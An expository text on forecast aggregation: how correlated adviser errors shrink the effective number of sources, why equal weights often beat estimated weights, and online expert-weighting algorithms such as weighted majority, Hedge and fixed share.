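|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The denominator, 1 + (n − 1)r, is the survey statistician Leslie Kish's "design effect", which measures how much less a pollster learns from clusters of similar people than from the same number of people picked separately. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent information sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. They called the upper bounds on that number "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, examined how much one more expert adds when correlated with those already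 consulted, which is usually very little.

If errors have a correlation of 0.9, roughly what Clemen and Winkler found among the econometric models, four models amount to 1.08 independent ones, and no number of models would amount to more than 1.11. Adding one equally accurate adviser with independent errors would raise either figure by 1, if the aggregator weighted that adviser correctly.

The formula assumes equally accurate advisers, the same correlation between every pair, and equal weights. Under the first two assumptions, equal weights are also the best weights. If the advisers differ, the formula still gives the right error variance for the equal average when r is the average covariance divided by the average variance. For Dana, Eli and Faye, r is then 0.23 and the effective number is 2.06. Dividing their average variance of 1.167 by 2.06 gives 0.567, as before. This figure does not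 show how much better other weights could do than the equal average. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) similarly summarizes the errors in surveys of professional forecasters by their average spread and average dependence, and finds that the benefit of a larger crowd shrinks rapidly.

Better recruiting cannot always raise a low effective number, because some of the overlap may come from uncertainty that no adviser could remove, as with the coin toss. If an unforeseeable oil shock adds the same random amount to every adviser's error, it adds the same constant to every entry of C. That raises r and lowers the effective number, but it leaves the best weights unchanged, because the variance of the combined error rises by that constant for any weights that sum to one.

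### Weighting groups

A full covariance matrix for three hundred forecasters requires 44,850 separate covariances. An aggregator who knows which forecasters read which newsletter can use a simpler method.

1. Average the forecasts within each group.
2. Work out the error variance of each group's average, v·[1 + (n − 1)r]/n, using that group's own size, variance and correlation.
3. Weight each group by its precision, which is 1 divided by this variance, and rescale the weights to sum to one.

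Averaging the forecasts within each group, then weighting those averages by their precision (the inverse of variance), gives exactly the same weights as the full formula if the members of each group are interchangeable and the groups' errors are independent of each other. Dana and Eli's average has a variance of 0.9 and Faye's forecast has a variance of 1.5, so the precisions are 1.111 and 0.667. Dana and Eli together get 62.5% of the weight, or 31.25% each, and Faye gets 37.5%.

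The method also works when all the groups share some error, as long as every pair of groups shares the same amount. Ana, Ben and Carl each had an error variance of 0.20. The covariance was 0.18 between Ben and Carl, who read the same newsletter, and 0.12 for the other pairs. Subtracting the common 0.12 leaves 0.08 for Ana and 0.07 for the average of Ben and Carl. This gives weights of 0.467 for Ana and 0.267 each for Ben and Carl, which reduce the error variance from 0.160 under equal weighting to 0.157.

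Unequal group sizes make a bigger difference. Suppose 40 forecasters read one newsletter and 10 read another. Each forecaster's error has a variance of 1, and errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group and zero between groups. The group averages then have error variances of 0.5125 and 0.55, so the larger group should get 52% of the weight. Weighting all 50 forecasters equally gives it 80% and raises the error variance of the combined forecast from 0.265 to 0.35. Averaging the two group averages would be almost as good as using the best weights, because the 30 extra readers of the first newsletter add so little information.

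The aggregator has to decide which advisers to group together. Clemen and Winkler suggest treating forecasters as interchangeable only within a type, such as econometric models, human judges or methods that extrapolate past trends. If the errors of the group averages still overlap to different degrees, the aggregator can apply the covariance formula to the averages instead of the individual advisers, which leaves a much smaller matrix to fill in.

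### Dependent votes

If all four advisers err independently, the three who are each right 70% of the time narrowly outvote the one who is right 90% of the time. But if one of the three copies another, their side has only two independent votes, with a combined weight of 1.69 against 2.20, so the strong adviser should win. When the three agree against the strong adviser, they are right 38% of the time, compared with 59% if their errors were independent. An aggregator that doesn't know about the copying still follows the three, so its accuracy over all questions falls from 91.0% to 86.8%, below the 90% it would get by always following the strong adviser.

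Partial copying is enough to change the decision. If the copier copies the other's answer on a random fraction of questions and otherwise votes independently, the correlation between their errors equals that fraction. The strong adviser should win once the fraction exceeds 24%.

The exact rule for dependent votes compares the probability of the whole pattern of votes if the answer is yes with its probability if the answer is no. Ten advisers can produce 1,024 patterns, so estimating these probabilities without a simple model of the dependence would require far more data than the aggregator has.

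Shapley and Grofman first considered interchangeable voters, for whom only the number of right votes matters. They proved that weighted voting is the best rule for such voters only if every possible majority is at least as likely to be right as wrong. Dependence between voters can break this condition. In their example, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, and the other two are each right 90% of the time. The voter who is certain to be wrong changes each time and can't be identified. A majority vote is right 81% of the time. A unanimous vote must be wrong, so following a two-to-one majority but doing the opposite of a unanimous vote is right 82% of the time.

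They then put nine such voters into three independent districts. A direct majority vote of all nine is right 88.6% of the time. Taking a majority in each district and then a majority of the districts raises this to 90.5%, which no set of individual weights can match. The errors within each district are negatively correlated, so the example does not represent people who read the same newsletter. It does show that when errors are dependent, voting in stages can be more accurate than any weighting of individual votes.

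In practice, Shapley and Grofman recommend sorting voters into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and giving each bloc the log-odds weight for its own accuracy. The copier and the person copied form one bloc that is right 70% of the time, so together they get a weight of 0.85 instead of 1.69. The method is exact if the blocs are independent and each has only one possible pattern of agreement, as here. In larger blocs, it treats a narrow vote the same as a unanimous one. Shapley and Grofman expect the approximation to be very good if correlations between blocs are small.

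The Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785, holds that if voters err independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reports that Ladha (1992) extended this conclusion to dependent voters whose average covariance is small enough. As with numerical forecasts, the variance of a large group's share of right votes is close to the average covariance between voters. If that covariance falls towards zero while average accuracy stays clearly above one half, the share of right votes settles above one half too.

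Whether the average covariance falls depends on how dependence among advisers changes as the group grows. If advisers come in cliques of five, two advisers picked at random from a large crowd almost never belong to the same clique, so the average covariance tends to zero. But if half of all advisers read the same newsletter, about a quarter of all pairs share it however large the crowd, and the average covariance doesn't tend to zero. Pivato also cites Dietrich and List (2004) for the extreme case in which all the voters rely on a few fallible sources, and even an enormous group can't be more reliable than those sources.

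### Shared errors and shared knowledge

How often advisers agree is a poor measure of how much their errors overlap. If errors are independent, two advisers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no questions, while two who are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%. An aggregator that discounted advisers for agreeing would penalise the first pair more, although they agree mainly because they are right.

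Correlation between numerical forecasts can also be mistaken for overlap in their errors. If daily temperature has a variance of 25, two forecasters' predictions will have a correlation of 0.96 even if their errors are independent, with a variance of 1 each. To measure the overlap, the aggregator has to subtract the outcome from each forecast first, and for votes has to look separately at the questions where the answer was yes and those where it was no.

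The aggregator should also count shared knowledge only once. Suppose everyone knows that the usual temperature for the date is 20°C. One forecaster learns of a wind that should add 3 degrees and forecasts 23°C. Another learns of clear skies that should add 1 degree and forecasts 21°C. The best combined forecast is 24°C, the sum of the two forecasts minus the 20 degrees that both include, but any average with positive weights stays between 21 and 23. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves more generally that if forecasters use different information accurately, an aggregator that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast fails to use some of that information.

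Probabilities work similarly. Suppose two advisers each say 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and both have read a poll that on its own would justify odds of 1.5 to 1. If the rest of their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 4 × 4 / 1.5 = 10.7 to 1, or 91%. Multiplying their odds without dividing by 1.5 would count the poll twice and give 94%. *Combining Overlapping Information* examines this problem for numerical and yes-or-no quantities. In each case the aggregator needs to know which evidence the advisers share, and their track records alone may not reveal it.

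### Dependence in expert panels

Kallen and Cooke tested whether experts err independently, using data from 28 panels run by the Delft University of Technology. For each seed question, they recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value. They then compared how often each pattern of highs and lows occurred with how often it would occur if each expert had the same overall rate of highs but erred independently of the others. They also simulated panels of independent experts, and rejected independence if the real panel's difference was larger than that of 95% of the simulated panels.

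One panel of eight experts answered 23 questions about how airborne material spreads after an accident. The correlations between their patterns of overestimates and underestimates averaged about 0.55. All eight experts were too low on eight of the questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question, given how often each expert was too low overall.

Twelve of the 26 panels with a reported result failed the test at the 5% level. Kallen and Cooke say this may be weaker evidence of dependence than many would have expected, but they also note that panels with more seed questions tended to fail. Ten of the 11 panels with at least 19 seed questions failed, compared with 2 of the 15 panels with fewer. The most likely explanation is that dependence is common and that ten or fifteen questions are too few to detect it. Passing the test on a short record is therefore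 a weak reason to use weights that assume independence.

Dependence was also hard to correct for, even once detected. Kallen and Cooke tried a model by Jouini and Clemen that combines the experts' distributions using a single average correlation. In the panel on airborne material, the combined distribution had a calibration score of 0.0001, compared with 0.15 for equal weighting. In a panel on office rents, it scored 0.02, compared with 0.12. The combined distributions were far too narrow because the model multiplies the experts' probability densities together without adjusting for overconfidence. The model also uses the same correlation for every pair of experts, although the correlations in the airborne material panel ranged from 0.23 to 0.76.

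## Estimating weights from a short record

The aggregator has to estimate the advisers' accuracies and the overlap of their errors from past questions. A formula that gives the best weights when given the true values can do worse than equal weighting when it uses estimates.

### Luck in a track record

Suppose one adviser is right 60% of the time and another 70%, and both have answered 50 questions with independent errors. The gap between their records averages 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of √((0.24 + 0.21)/50), or about 9.5 points. If a coin flip breaks ties, the weaker adviser ranks first about 15% of the time. Cutting that to 5% takes about 120 questions. For advisers who are right 65% and 70% of the time, it takes about 470, or nine years of weekly questions.

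Two advisers are easier to rank when their errors overlap, because they tend to miss the same questions. With an error correlation of 0.5, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order after 50 questions falls to about 7%.

A short record gives a less reliable estimate of the weights than of the ranking. After 50 questions, the better adviser's observed accuracy will usually be between 57% and 83%. The estimated log-odds weight could therefore fall anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6, when the correct weight is 0.85.

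Picking the apparent best from a large pool adds a further error, because the adviser with the best record has usually been lucky as well as good. If 100 advisers have true accuracies that average 65%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each answers 50 questions, the variance in their records is 0.0025 from skill plus 0.0045 from luck. Skill therefore accounts for only 36% of the variance. The top record will be about 86%. The best estimate of that adviser's true accuracy is the group's average plus 36% of the adviser's lead over it, or about 72%, and later results will fall back towards that level. An aggregator who treated 86% as the true accuracy would give this adviser nearly twice the proper log-odds weight.

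In this example, skill accounts for n/(n + 90) of the observed variance of the records after n questions, where 90 is the luck variance of a single question (0.225) divided by the variance in skill. An aggregator can estimate the variance in skill by taking the observed variance of the records and subtracting the variance expected from luck. If advisers differ less in skill, they need longer records for skill to account for the same share.

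### Too many numbers to learn

The covariance formula requires far more than one accuracy figure per adviser. For 50 advisers, it requires estimates of 50 error variances and 1,225 covariances. With only 49 past outcomes, some set of weights would almost always have predicted every outcome perfectly, even if the advisers were poor, but those weights would be almost no help in predicting the fiftieth.

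With more outcomes than advisers, a standard result from regression gives the average cost. Wang and colleagues note that estimating the covariance weights is the same as fitting a least-squares regression whose coefficients sum to one. If errors are normal, average zero and are independent from one question to the next, then N advisers and T past questions give

expected error variance = k · (T − 1)/(T − N)

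where k is the error variance of the true best weights. The table shows the percentage increase over k.

| Past questions | 2 advisers | 5 advisers | 10 advisers | 50 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.6% | 16% | 45% | no solution |
| 60 | 1.7% | 7.3% | 18% | 490% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 4.2% | 10% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.8% | 11% |

The best weights for Dana, Eli and Faye improve on equal weighting by less than 1%. Their record would need to cover more than 273 questions before estimated weights could be expected to beat the plain average.

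The individual weights are much less certain when two advisers are near-clones, because the two-adviser formula divides by the variance of the difference between their errors, which is then close to zero. If their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.05 and a correlation of 0.98, the first adviser's best weight is 1.65, but an estimate from 50 questions has a standard error of 0.68. For two equally accurate advisers with independent errors, the standard error would be 0.07.

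This does little damage while the two advisers stay alike. The estimated weights may be 2.5 and −1.5, but the forecasts they multiply are nearly the same, so most of the mistake cancels. It can do much more damage if one adviser changes method. If their errors became independent, the weights of 1.65 and −0.65 would give an error variance of 3.2, compared with 0.53 for the plain average.

Missing answers shorten the record further. If each adviser answers a random 60 of 100 questions, two advisers have only about 36 in common. The aggregator then estimates each covariance from a different set of questions, and the estimates may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose three advisers each have an error variance of 1, and the estimated correlations are 0.9 for the first and second, 0.9 for the second and third, and 0.3 for the first and third. No real errors could have these correlations, because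 if the first two are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. The formula still produces weights of −0.33, 1.67 and −0.33, with a calculated error variance of 1.07, which is worse than using any one adviser alone.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have run into these problems for half a century. In 2004 James Stock and Mark Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations of forecasts beat sophisticated ones in practice. According to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017), the schemes that did best in Stock and Watson's comparison were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data.

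In the M4 competition, one of the largest comparisons, forecasters submitted methods for 100,000 time series. Wang and colleagues report that an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and that the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. The second-place method estimated weights for nine models, but it learned how to weight them from 42 statistical features of the series across the whole collection. The other two methods in the top three also drew on all the series. So M4 is evidence against fitting weights to one short series, and if anything it supports fitting them to a very long record.

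Surveys of economists offer no such collection to learn from. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried trimmed means, performance weights, least-squares weights and several other schemes on the European Central Bank's survey. Few beat the simple average for GDP growth or unemployment, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. Radchenko and colleagues later beat the simple average on the same survey.

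### Why equal weights do so well

*A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to estimation error, based on simulations and a reanalysis of some of Stock and Watson's data. If the best weights are close to equal, a plain average introduces a small, consistent error, while estimated weights introduce a larger, unpredictable one. *Combining Forecasts* (Wallis, 2011) adds that competing forecasts often have similar error variances in practice, so the best weights are often close to equal.

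Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out the cost for two unbiased forecasts. The error of the combination is e₂ + w(e₁ − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the two forecasts' errors. If the estimated weight w is independent of the current forecasts, its randomness adds

var(w) · var(e₁ − e₂)

to the error variance. Equal weights avoid this term, because 1/2 has no variance. When the same data produce both the weights and the forecasts, w and the forecasts may be correlated, and the combination can then be biased even though each forecast is unbiased.

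They also simulated two forecasts of a time series a million times, with a record of 30 periods. When the forecasts were equally accurate, estimated covariance weights had an error variance 3–4% higher than equal weights, close to the 3.6% in the table above. Weights based on accuracy alone had an error variance at most about 1% higher. In a second set of 13 cases, where accuracy differed, the covariance weights did up to about 15% better than equal weights but beat them in only six cases, one of them by a very small margin. Accuracy-only weights beat equal weights in ten cases, and where the covariance weights had their largest gain, accuracy-only weights achieved nearly all of it.

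The same arithmetic fits Clemen and Winkler's four econometric models. With four advisers and twenty observations, estimation error should raise the error variance by 19%, so switching to the true best weights would cut it by 16%. Switching to the simple average actually cut the mean squared error by 17.6%. Estimation error could account for almost all of that reduction if the true best weights were nearly equal.

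A second explanation is structural breaks, which *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions. After such a break, even a long record reflects relationships that no longer hold.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) instead argues that standard tests have little power to detect a real difference between two combinations that use the same statistical models with different weights, because uncertainty in the models themselves can hide the effect of the weights. Even without that uncertainty, small gains are hard to detect. If equal weighting has an error variance 5% higher than the best weights, an aggregator who already knows the best weights needs a little over 300 questions for an even chance of a statistically significant result. Many published "ties" with the simple average are therefore weak evidence about whether the weights made any difference, or one worth having.

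### Evidence from 2026

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) state in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights are best exactly when every row of the error covariance matrix has the same sum, meaning that each adviser shares the same total amount of error with the group. Dana, Eli and Faye meet this condition when the correlation between Dana's and Eli's errors is 0.5, because every row then sums to 1.5.

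One study combined forecasts from 13 predictors of American stock returns between 1996 and 2019. For returns one month ahead, neither equal weights nor estimated covariance weights beat using the historical average as the forecast, but a mixture of the two reduced mean squared error by up to 5.4% relative to that average. The mixture was close to equal weights at short horizons and moved away from them at longer ones. At 12 and 24 months, a version of the covariance weights that corrected for bias and favoured recent data did best. The overall gains were smaller when the data were extended to the end of 2024.

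*The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two families of time-series models. The learned combination beat the plain average of the two between 49% and 59% of the time, depending on the dataset, so the added complexity brought little benefit.

Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, found that a combined forecast's errors can persist from one period to the next, a fault that the choice of weights does not address. In Bates and Granger's airline example, the two forecasts had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had 150, but the average tended to err in the same direction from month to month. Adding half of last month's error to this month's forecast reduced the mean squared error to 103, a bigger gain than combining had achieved. In the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, a similar correction often helped the plain average and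 made badly performing covariance weights competitive, though the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. Least-squares weights are also less precise when estimated from fifty persistent errors than from fifty independent ones.

### Remedies

A remedy for estimation error accepts some bias, meaning accuracy lost even with an endless record, in return for less variance from estimation.

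The most direct remedy is to shrink the weights towards equality. Each adviser gets λ/N + (1 − λ)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the estimated weight and λ runs from 0 to 1. Let g be the proportional excess in error variance from using equal weights, and c the excess from using estimated ones. Under the assumptions behind the table, the mixture has an expected excess of λ²g + (1 − λ)²c. With ten advisers and 100 questions, c is 10%. If g is also 10%, setting λ to 0.5 reduces the excess to 5%. Feng and colleagues choose λ from the data.

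1. Estimate the covariance weights on the first part of the record.
2. On the second part, compute the mean squared error E of the equal average, the mean squared error F of the estimated weights, and the mean product H of their errors.
3. Set λ = (F − H)/(E + F − 2H), replacing a negative result with 0 and a result above 1 with 1.

This applies the two-adviser formula to the two combinations. If E is 0.57, F is 0.70 and H is 0.55, then λ is 0.88, so the final weights are mostly equal. The drawbacks are that the aggregator underuses real differences in skill and needs enough questions to split.

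Inverse-variance weights ignore the covariances, so 50 advisers require 50 estimates instead of 1,275. If the advisers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, estimation raises the error variance by a fraction of only about 2/T, or 2% after 100 questions, however many advisers there are. Smith and Wallis recommend these weights over the full formula when the aggregator insists on estimating weights. But ignoring the covariances causes double counting, a bias that no amount of data would fix. For Dana, Eli and Faye, accuracy-only weights did worse than equal weights even with the variances known exactly. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) describes a compromise by Soule and colleagues that keeps each adviser's own variance but uses one correlation for every pair. This requires 51 estimates,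 though a single correlation cannot single out two clones.

To avoid negative weights, the aggregator chooses the weights that minimise the past squared error among those that are zero or above and sum to one. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, computed optimal weights for the euro-area survey, and Wang and colleagues describe a version of this approach with both constraints. Forbidding negative weights rules out large weights that cancel each other. If every entry of the estimated matrix is wrong by at most a, the calculated error variance is wrong by at most a times the square of the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is 1 when no weight is negative. For weights of 1.65 and −0.65 it is 2.3, which makes this bound more than five times as large. However, the aggregator cannot use advisers like Hugo, whose forecasts help only when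 they get a negative weight.

Pooling similar advisers also reduces the number of weights to estimate. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure by Aiolfi and Timmermann that sorts forecasts into clusters by past performance, averages within each cluster, and estimates weights only for the cluster averages. Five clusters require estimates of 5 variances and 10 covariances. With 100 questions, the expected loss from estimation falls from 98% for fifty separate weights to about 4%. However, the aggregator ignores any differences within a cluster, and if some members were placed there because of lucky forecasts, the weight they share also partly reflects luck.

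Trimming needs no track record. The aggregator drops the highest and lowest forecasts on the current question, perhaps a tenth at each end, and averages the rest. This removes the variance that typing errors and wild guesses cause, and it helps most when forecasts are widely scattered. It also discards a forecaster whose forecast is extreme because they know something the others don't. Su and colleagues instead lower an adviser's weight gradually with distance from the consensus, while pulling the weights towards a set based on past performance. An adviser with a good record therefore keeps some influence even when far from the consensus. Their method beat its benchmarks on Walmart sales and on the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose participants change over the years.

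Finally, the aggregator can rank the advisers, keep the best few and weight them equally. In the pool of 100, the top ten would have an average record of about 80% and an average true accuracy of about 70%. That is only two points below the expected accuracy of the top adviser alone, and the ten advisers' errors can partly cancel. Equal weights within the set remove the variance from estimating exact weights, and confusing the tenth-best adviser with the eleventh matters little. But the method introduces bias by discarding whatever the other ninety knew, and a ranking by accuracy may select ten people who read the same newsletter and so make similar errors. Lichtendahl and Winkler's version, as Wang and colleagues describe it, therefore first drops models that do worse than a naive benchmark and then excludes pairs with highly correlated errors. Studies of human judgment have tested small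 selected crowds more directly.

### How long a record is long enough

The regression result gives a rule of thumb. Estimated covariance weights can be expected to beat equal weights when

T > N + (N − 1)/g

If the best weights would give a 10% advantage, the record needs 100 questions for ten advisers and 540 for fifty, or roughly ten per adviser. If the advantage is only 5%, it needs about twenty per adviser. For accuracy-only weights, the condition is nearer to T > 2/g, where g is now the advantage of those weights, so a few dozen questions may be enough. But with independent errors, that advantage reaches 10% only if half of the advisers have nearly twice the error variance of the other half.

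The rule helps explain why weighting works so well in weather forecasting. For the eleven French temperature forecasts, the equal average had a mean squared error about 31% higher than the best fixed combination. With a gap that large, estimated weights need only about 43 independent outcomes to beat the equal average, and a weather service collects far more. A panel of economists with similar models and four outcomes a year may never collect enough.

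The aggregator doesn't know g beforehand, and the rule optimistically assumes normal, independent errors and a matrix that never changes. *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026) estimated weights for electricity prices from 1,085 past cycles. The fullest version had a covariance matrix for 240 series, about four and a half cycles per series, and it performed poorly. The paper attributes this mainly to the correlations between experts and much less to the method of shrinking the matrix. One possible reason is that those correlations drift. If so, using older data would make the weights more precise but also more out of date.

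## Updating weights after each outcome

Fitting weights to a past record assumes that advisers will keep behaving as they did. A family of methods from computer science does not need this assumption. The aggregator starts with equal weights and, after each outcome, lowers the weights of advisers who did badly. These methods have a performance guarantee that holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes.

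### Weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, describe the simplest version, for yes-or-no votes.

1. Give every adviser a weight of 1.
2. Add up the weights behind yes and behind no, and publish the answer with the larger total.
3. After the outcome, multiply the weight of every adviser who was wrong by a factor β, which is at least 0 and below 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new question.

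In the original version, the aggregator cuts weights only after its own mistakes, but the same bound holds for both versions. In this example, β is one half, and the brackets show each adviser's weight at the time of the vote.

| Question | Ana | Ben | Carl | Weight for yes / no | Published | Outcome | Total weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes (1) | no (1) | no (1) | 1 / 2 | no | yes | 2 |
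| 2 | yes (1) | yes (0.5) | no (0.5) | 1.5 / 0.5 | yes | yes | 1.75 |
| 3 | no (1) | yes (0.5) | yes (0.25) | 0.75 / 1 | no | no | 1.375 |
| 4 | yes (1) | no (0.25) | no (0.125) | 1 / 0.375 | yes | no | 0.875 |
| 5 | yes (0.5) | no (0.25) | no (0.125) | 0.5 / 0.375 | yes | yes | 0.6875 |

The aggregator makes two mistakes, Ana one, Ben three and Carl four. A simple majority would make three, because Ben and Carl would outvote Ana on questions 1, 3 and 5.

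The proof of the bound follows the total weight. When the aggregator errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. Halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total, so after M mistakes the total is at most N × (3/4)^M, where N is the number of advisers. The best adviser, who has made m mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Therefore (1/2)^m ≤ N × (3/4)^M, and taking logarithms gives

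M ≤ 2.41 × (m + log₂ N)

If each mistake halves an adviser's weight and the best of 300 advisers is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions, the aggregator is wrong on at most 260. More generally, if each mistake multiplies an adviser's weight by β, the aggregator makes at most [ln N + m ln(1/β)] / ln(2/(1 + β)) mistakes, where N is the number of advisers and m is the number of mistakes the best one makes. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the multiplier on m from 2.41 to 2.05, but raises the part of the bound that depends on N from 20 mistakes to 111, so a gentler penalty lowers the bound only over a long run of questions. Setting β = 0 removes an adviser after one mistake. The aggregator then makes at most eight mistakes if one of the 300 never errs, but it runs out of advisers if they all err at least once.

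No choice of β, or any other fixed rule for turning votes into a yes or no, brings the multiplier below 2. Suppose one adviser always says yes, another always says no, and every outcome is the opposite of what the aggregator publishes. The aggregator is wrong every time, while the better adviser is wrong at most half the time.

Randomising removes the factor of two from the deterministic bound. The aggregator picks an adviser with probability proportional to weight and repeats that adviser's vote, so advisers with 51% of the weight determine its prediction only 51% of the time. If the aggregator cuts each wrong adviser's weight by a fraction η, Dartmouth's *The Experts Problem* (2020) proves that the expected number of mistakes is at most (1 + η)m plus a term proportional to (ln N)/η. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) shows that the best possible randomised bound is half the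 deterministic one, up to negligible terms.

### Exponential weights

Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended the method from votes to any loss with a limited range. They imagine a gambler who keeps losing on horses and divides each race's stake among friends according to how well the friends have been doing. Their algorithm, Hedge, in its usual form gives adviser i the weight

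wᵢ ∝ exp(−η × adviser i's total past loss)

where η is the learning rate. An equivalent rule is to multiply each weight by exp(−η × latest loss) after every question. The aggregator has to see every adviser's loss, though a relative called EXP4 works with bandit feedback.

For losses between 0 and 1 and T questions, de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give the standard bound:

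regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

Raising the learning rate η reduces the first term, which comes from not knowing at the start who is best, but increases the second, which comes from reacting to luck. The two terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound is √(T ln N / 2). For large N and T, no method has a better worst case.

The bound depends on the logarithm of N, so it grows slowly as advisers are added. Going from 300 to 90,000 only doubles ln N. The bound is much less useful when the record is short. With 300 advisers and fifty weekly questions it is 11.9, nearly the 12.5 that someone who always said 50% would lose in total. With 5,000 questions it is 119, or 0.024 a question.

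The regret bound is much tighter for squared losses on probability forecasts. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, note that the bound's second term disappears for losses with enough curvature. Squared loss has enough curvature when η is 0.5 or less and the aggregator publishes the weighted average. At η = 0.5, the regret is at most 2 ln N, which is 11.4 for 300 advisers regardless of the number of questions. Over 5,000 questions, that is 0.0023 per question.

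These guarantees hold even if advisers make correlated errors, their skill changes, or the future differs from the past. They also hold if an opponent who knows the algorithm chooses the outcomes. But they limit only regret, so if all 300 forecasters are poor, the aggregator may be just as poor. It may also do worse than equal weighting. Because the bound applies to the total, the aggregator can still do badly for a month during a decade in which it does well overall.

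### The link to Bayes' rule

The logarithmic loss of a forecast is −ln q, where q is the probability the adviser gave to what happened. With η = 1, multiplying a weight by exp(−loss) means multiplying it by q. This is Bayes' rule applied to which adviser has the right model. If Ana says 90%, Ben and Carl say 60%, and the event happens, weights that started equal become proportional to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, or 43%, 29% and 29%.

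The bound holds because the probability that the aggregator gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the N advisers' probabilities for that sequence, so it is at least 1/N of the best adviser's. Taking logarithms shows that the regret is at most ln N, or 5.7 for 300 advisers, however many outcomes there are. The proof doesn't require any adviser's model to be right, so the bound holds even where the Bayesian reading of the weights makes no sense.

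Here, Bayes' rule gives the probability that each adviser is the one to believe. As the record grows, that probability usually concentrates on one adviser, even if several have useful information. The log-odds weights for votes also came from Bayes' rule, but it was used there to find the probability of the answer, with each adviser supplying separate evidence.

### Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate η determines how strongly a difference in total loss affects advisers' relative weights. With η = 0.5, an adviser whose total loss is 10 units below another's gets 148 times the weight. With η = 0.0955, the best setting in the general bound for 300 advisers and 5,000 questions, the same difference gives the adviser only 2.6 times the weight.

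As η grows without limit, the aggregator puts all its weight on the adviser with the lowest total loss so far. This rule, "follow the leader", works well when one adviser is steadily better than the rest, because its regret is at most the number of times the lead changes. De Rooij and colleagues show how it fails with an example in which one adviser loses ½, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while a second loses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. From the second question on, the current leader always loses 1. The aggregator therefore loses 1 on almost every question, while each adviser does so only about half the time, so the regret after T questions is about T/2.

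A fixed η also requires the aggregator to know T beforehand. It can instead lower the rate as questions accumulate, which roughly doubles the general bound to √(2T ln N). De Rooij and colleagues' own method, AdaHedge, sets the rate from experience:

ηₜ = (ln N) / Δ

Here Δ is the sum, over past questions, of the difference between the aggregator's loss and −(1/η) ln Σ wᵢ exp(−η × loss of i). The difference is zero when all the advisers who hold weight have the same loss, and it grows as their losses diverge. Δ starts at zero, so AdaHedge begins by following the leader, and it reacts less sharply to differences in past loss only as Δ grows. Its regret never exceeds 2Δ.

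The FlipFlop algorithm alternates between AdaHedge and following the leader. Its regret is at most a constant factor times the smaller of the leader rule's actual regret and AdaHedge's guaranteed bound. Running Hedge on top of the two rules would not achieve this, because the extra layer could add regret of order √T even when one of the rules has almost none.

### When skill changes

Plain exponential weights count old losses as heavily as recent ones. If an adviser did badly for years and then bought a far better model, their old losses would still count in full. An adviser whose total loss is 40 units higher than another's has to make up all 40 to catch up.

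One solution is to discount old losses. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (Chernov and Zhdanov, 2010) multiplies each running total by a factor α just below 1 before adding the new loss. With α = 0.98, a loss from 34 questions ago counts half as much as a new one. For losses between 0 and 1 and a constant α, the discounted regret is at most √(ln N / (1 − α)). With ten advisers and α = 0.98, this bound is 10.7. The largest possible discounted loss is 50, so the bound is about 0.21 per question. More questions don't tighten it, because the aggregator discards old evidence as fast as new evidence arrives.

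Another solution, fixed share, puts a floor under the weights. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the aggregator with the best sequence of advisers, in which the best one may change k times. After the usual update, the aggregator takes a fraction α of all the weight and divides it equally:

new weight = α/N + (1 − α) × updated weight

With ten advisers and α = 0.01, no adviser's weight falls below 0.001. At a learning rate of 0.5, an adviser who suddenly improves needs to beat the leader by at most about 14 units to overtake them, however bad the adviser's earlier record. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) points out that α = 0 gives the ordinary Bayesian mixture and α = 1 gives weights that never change.

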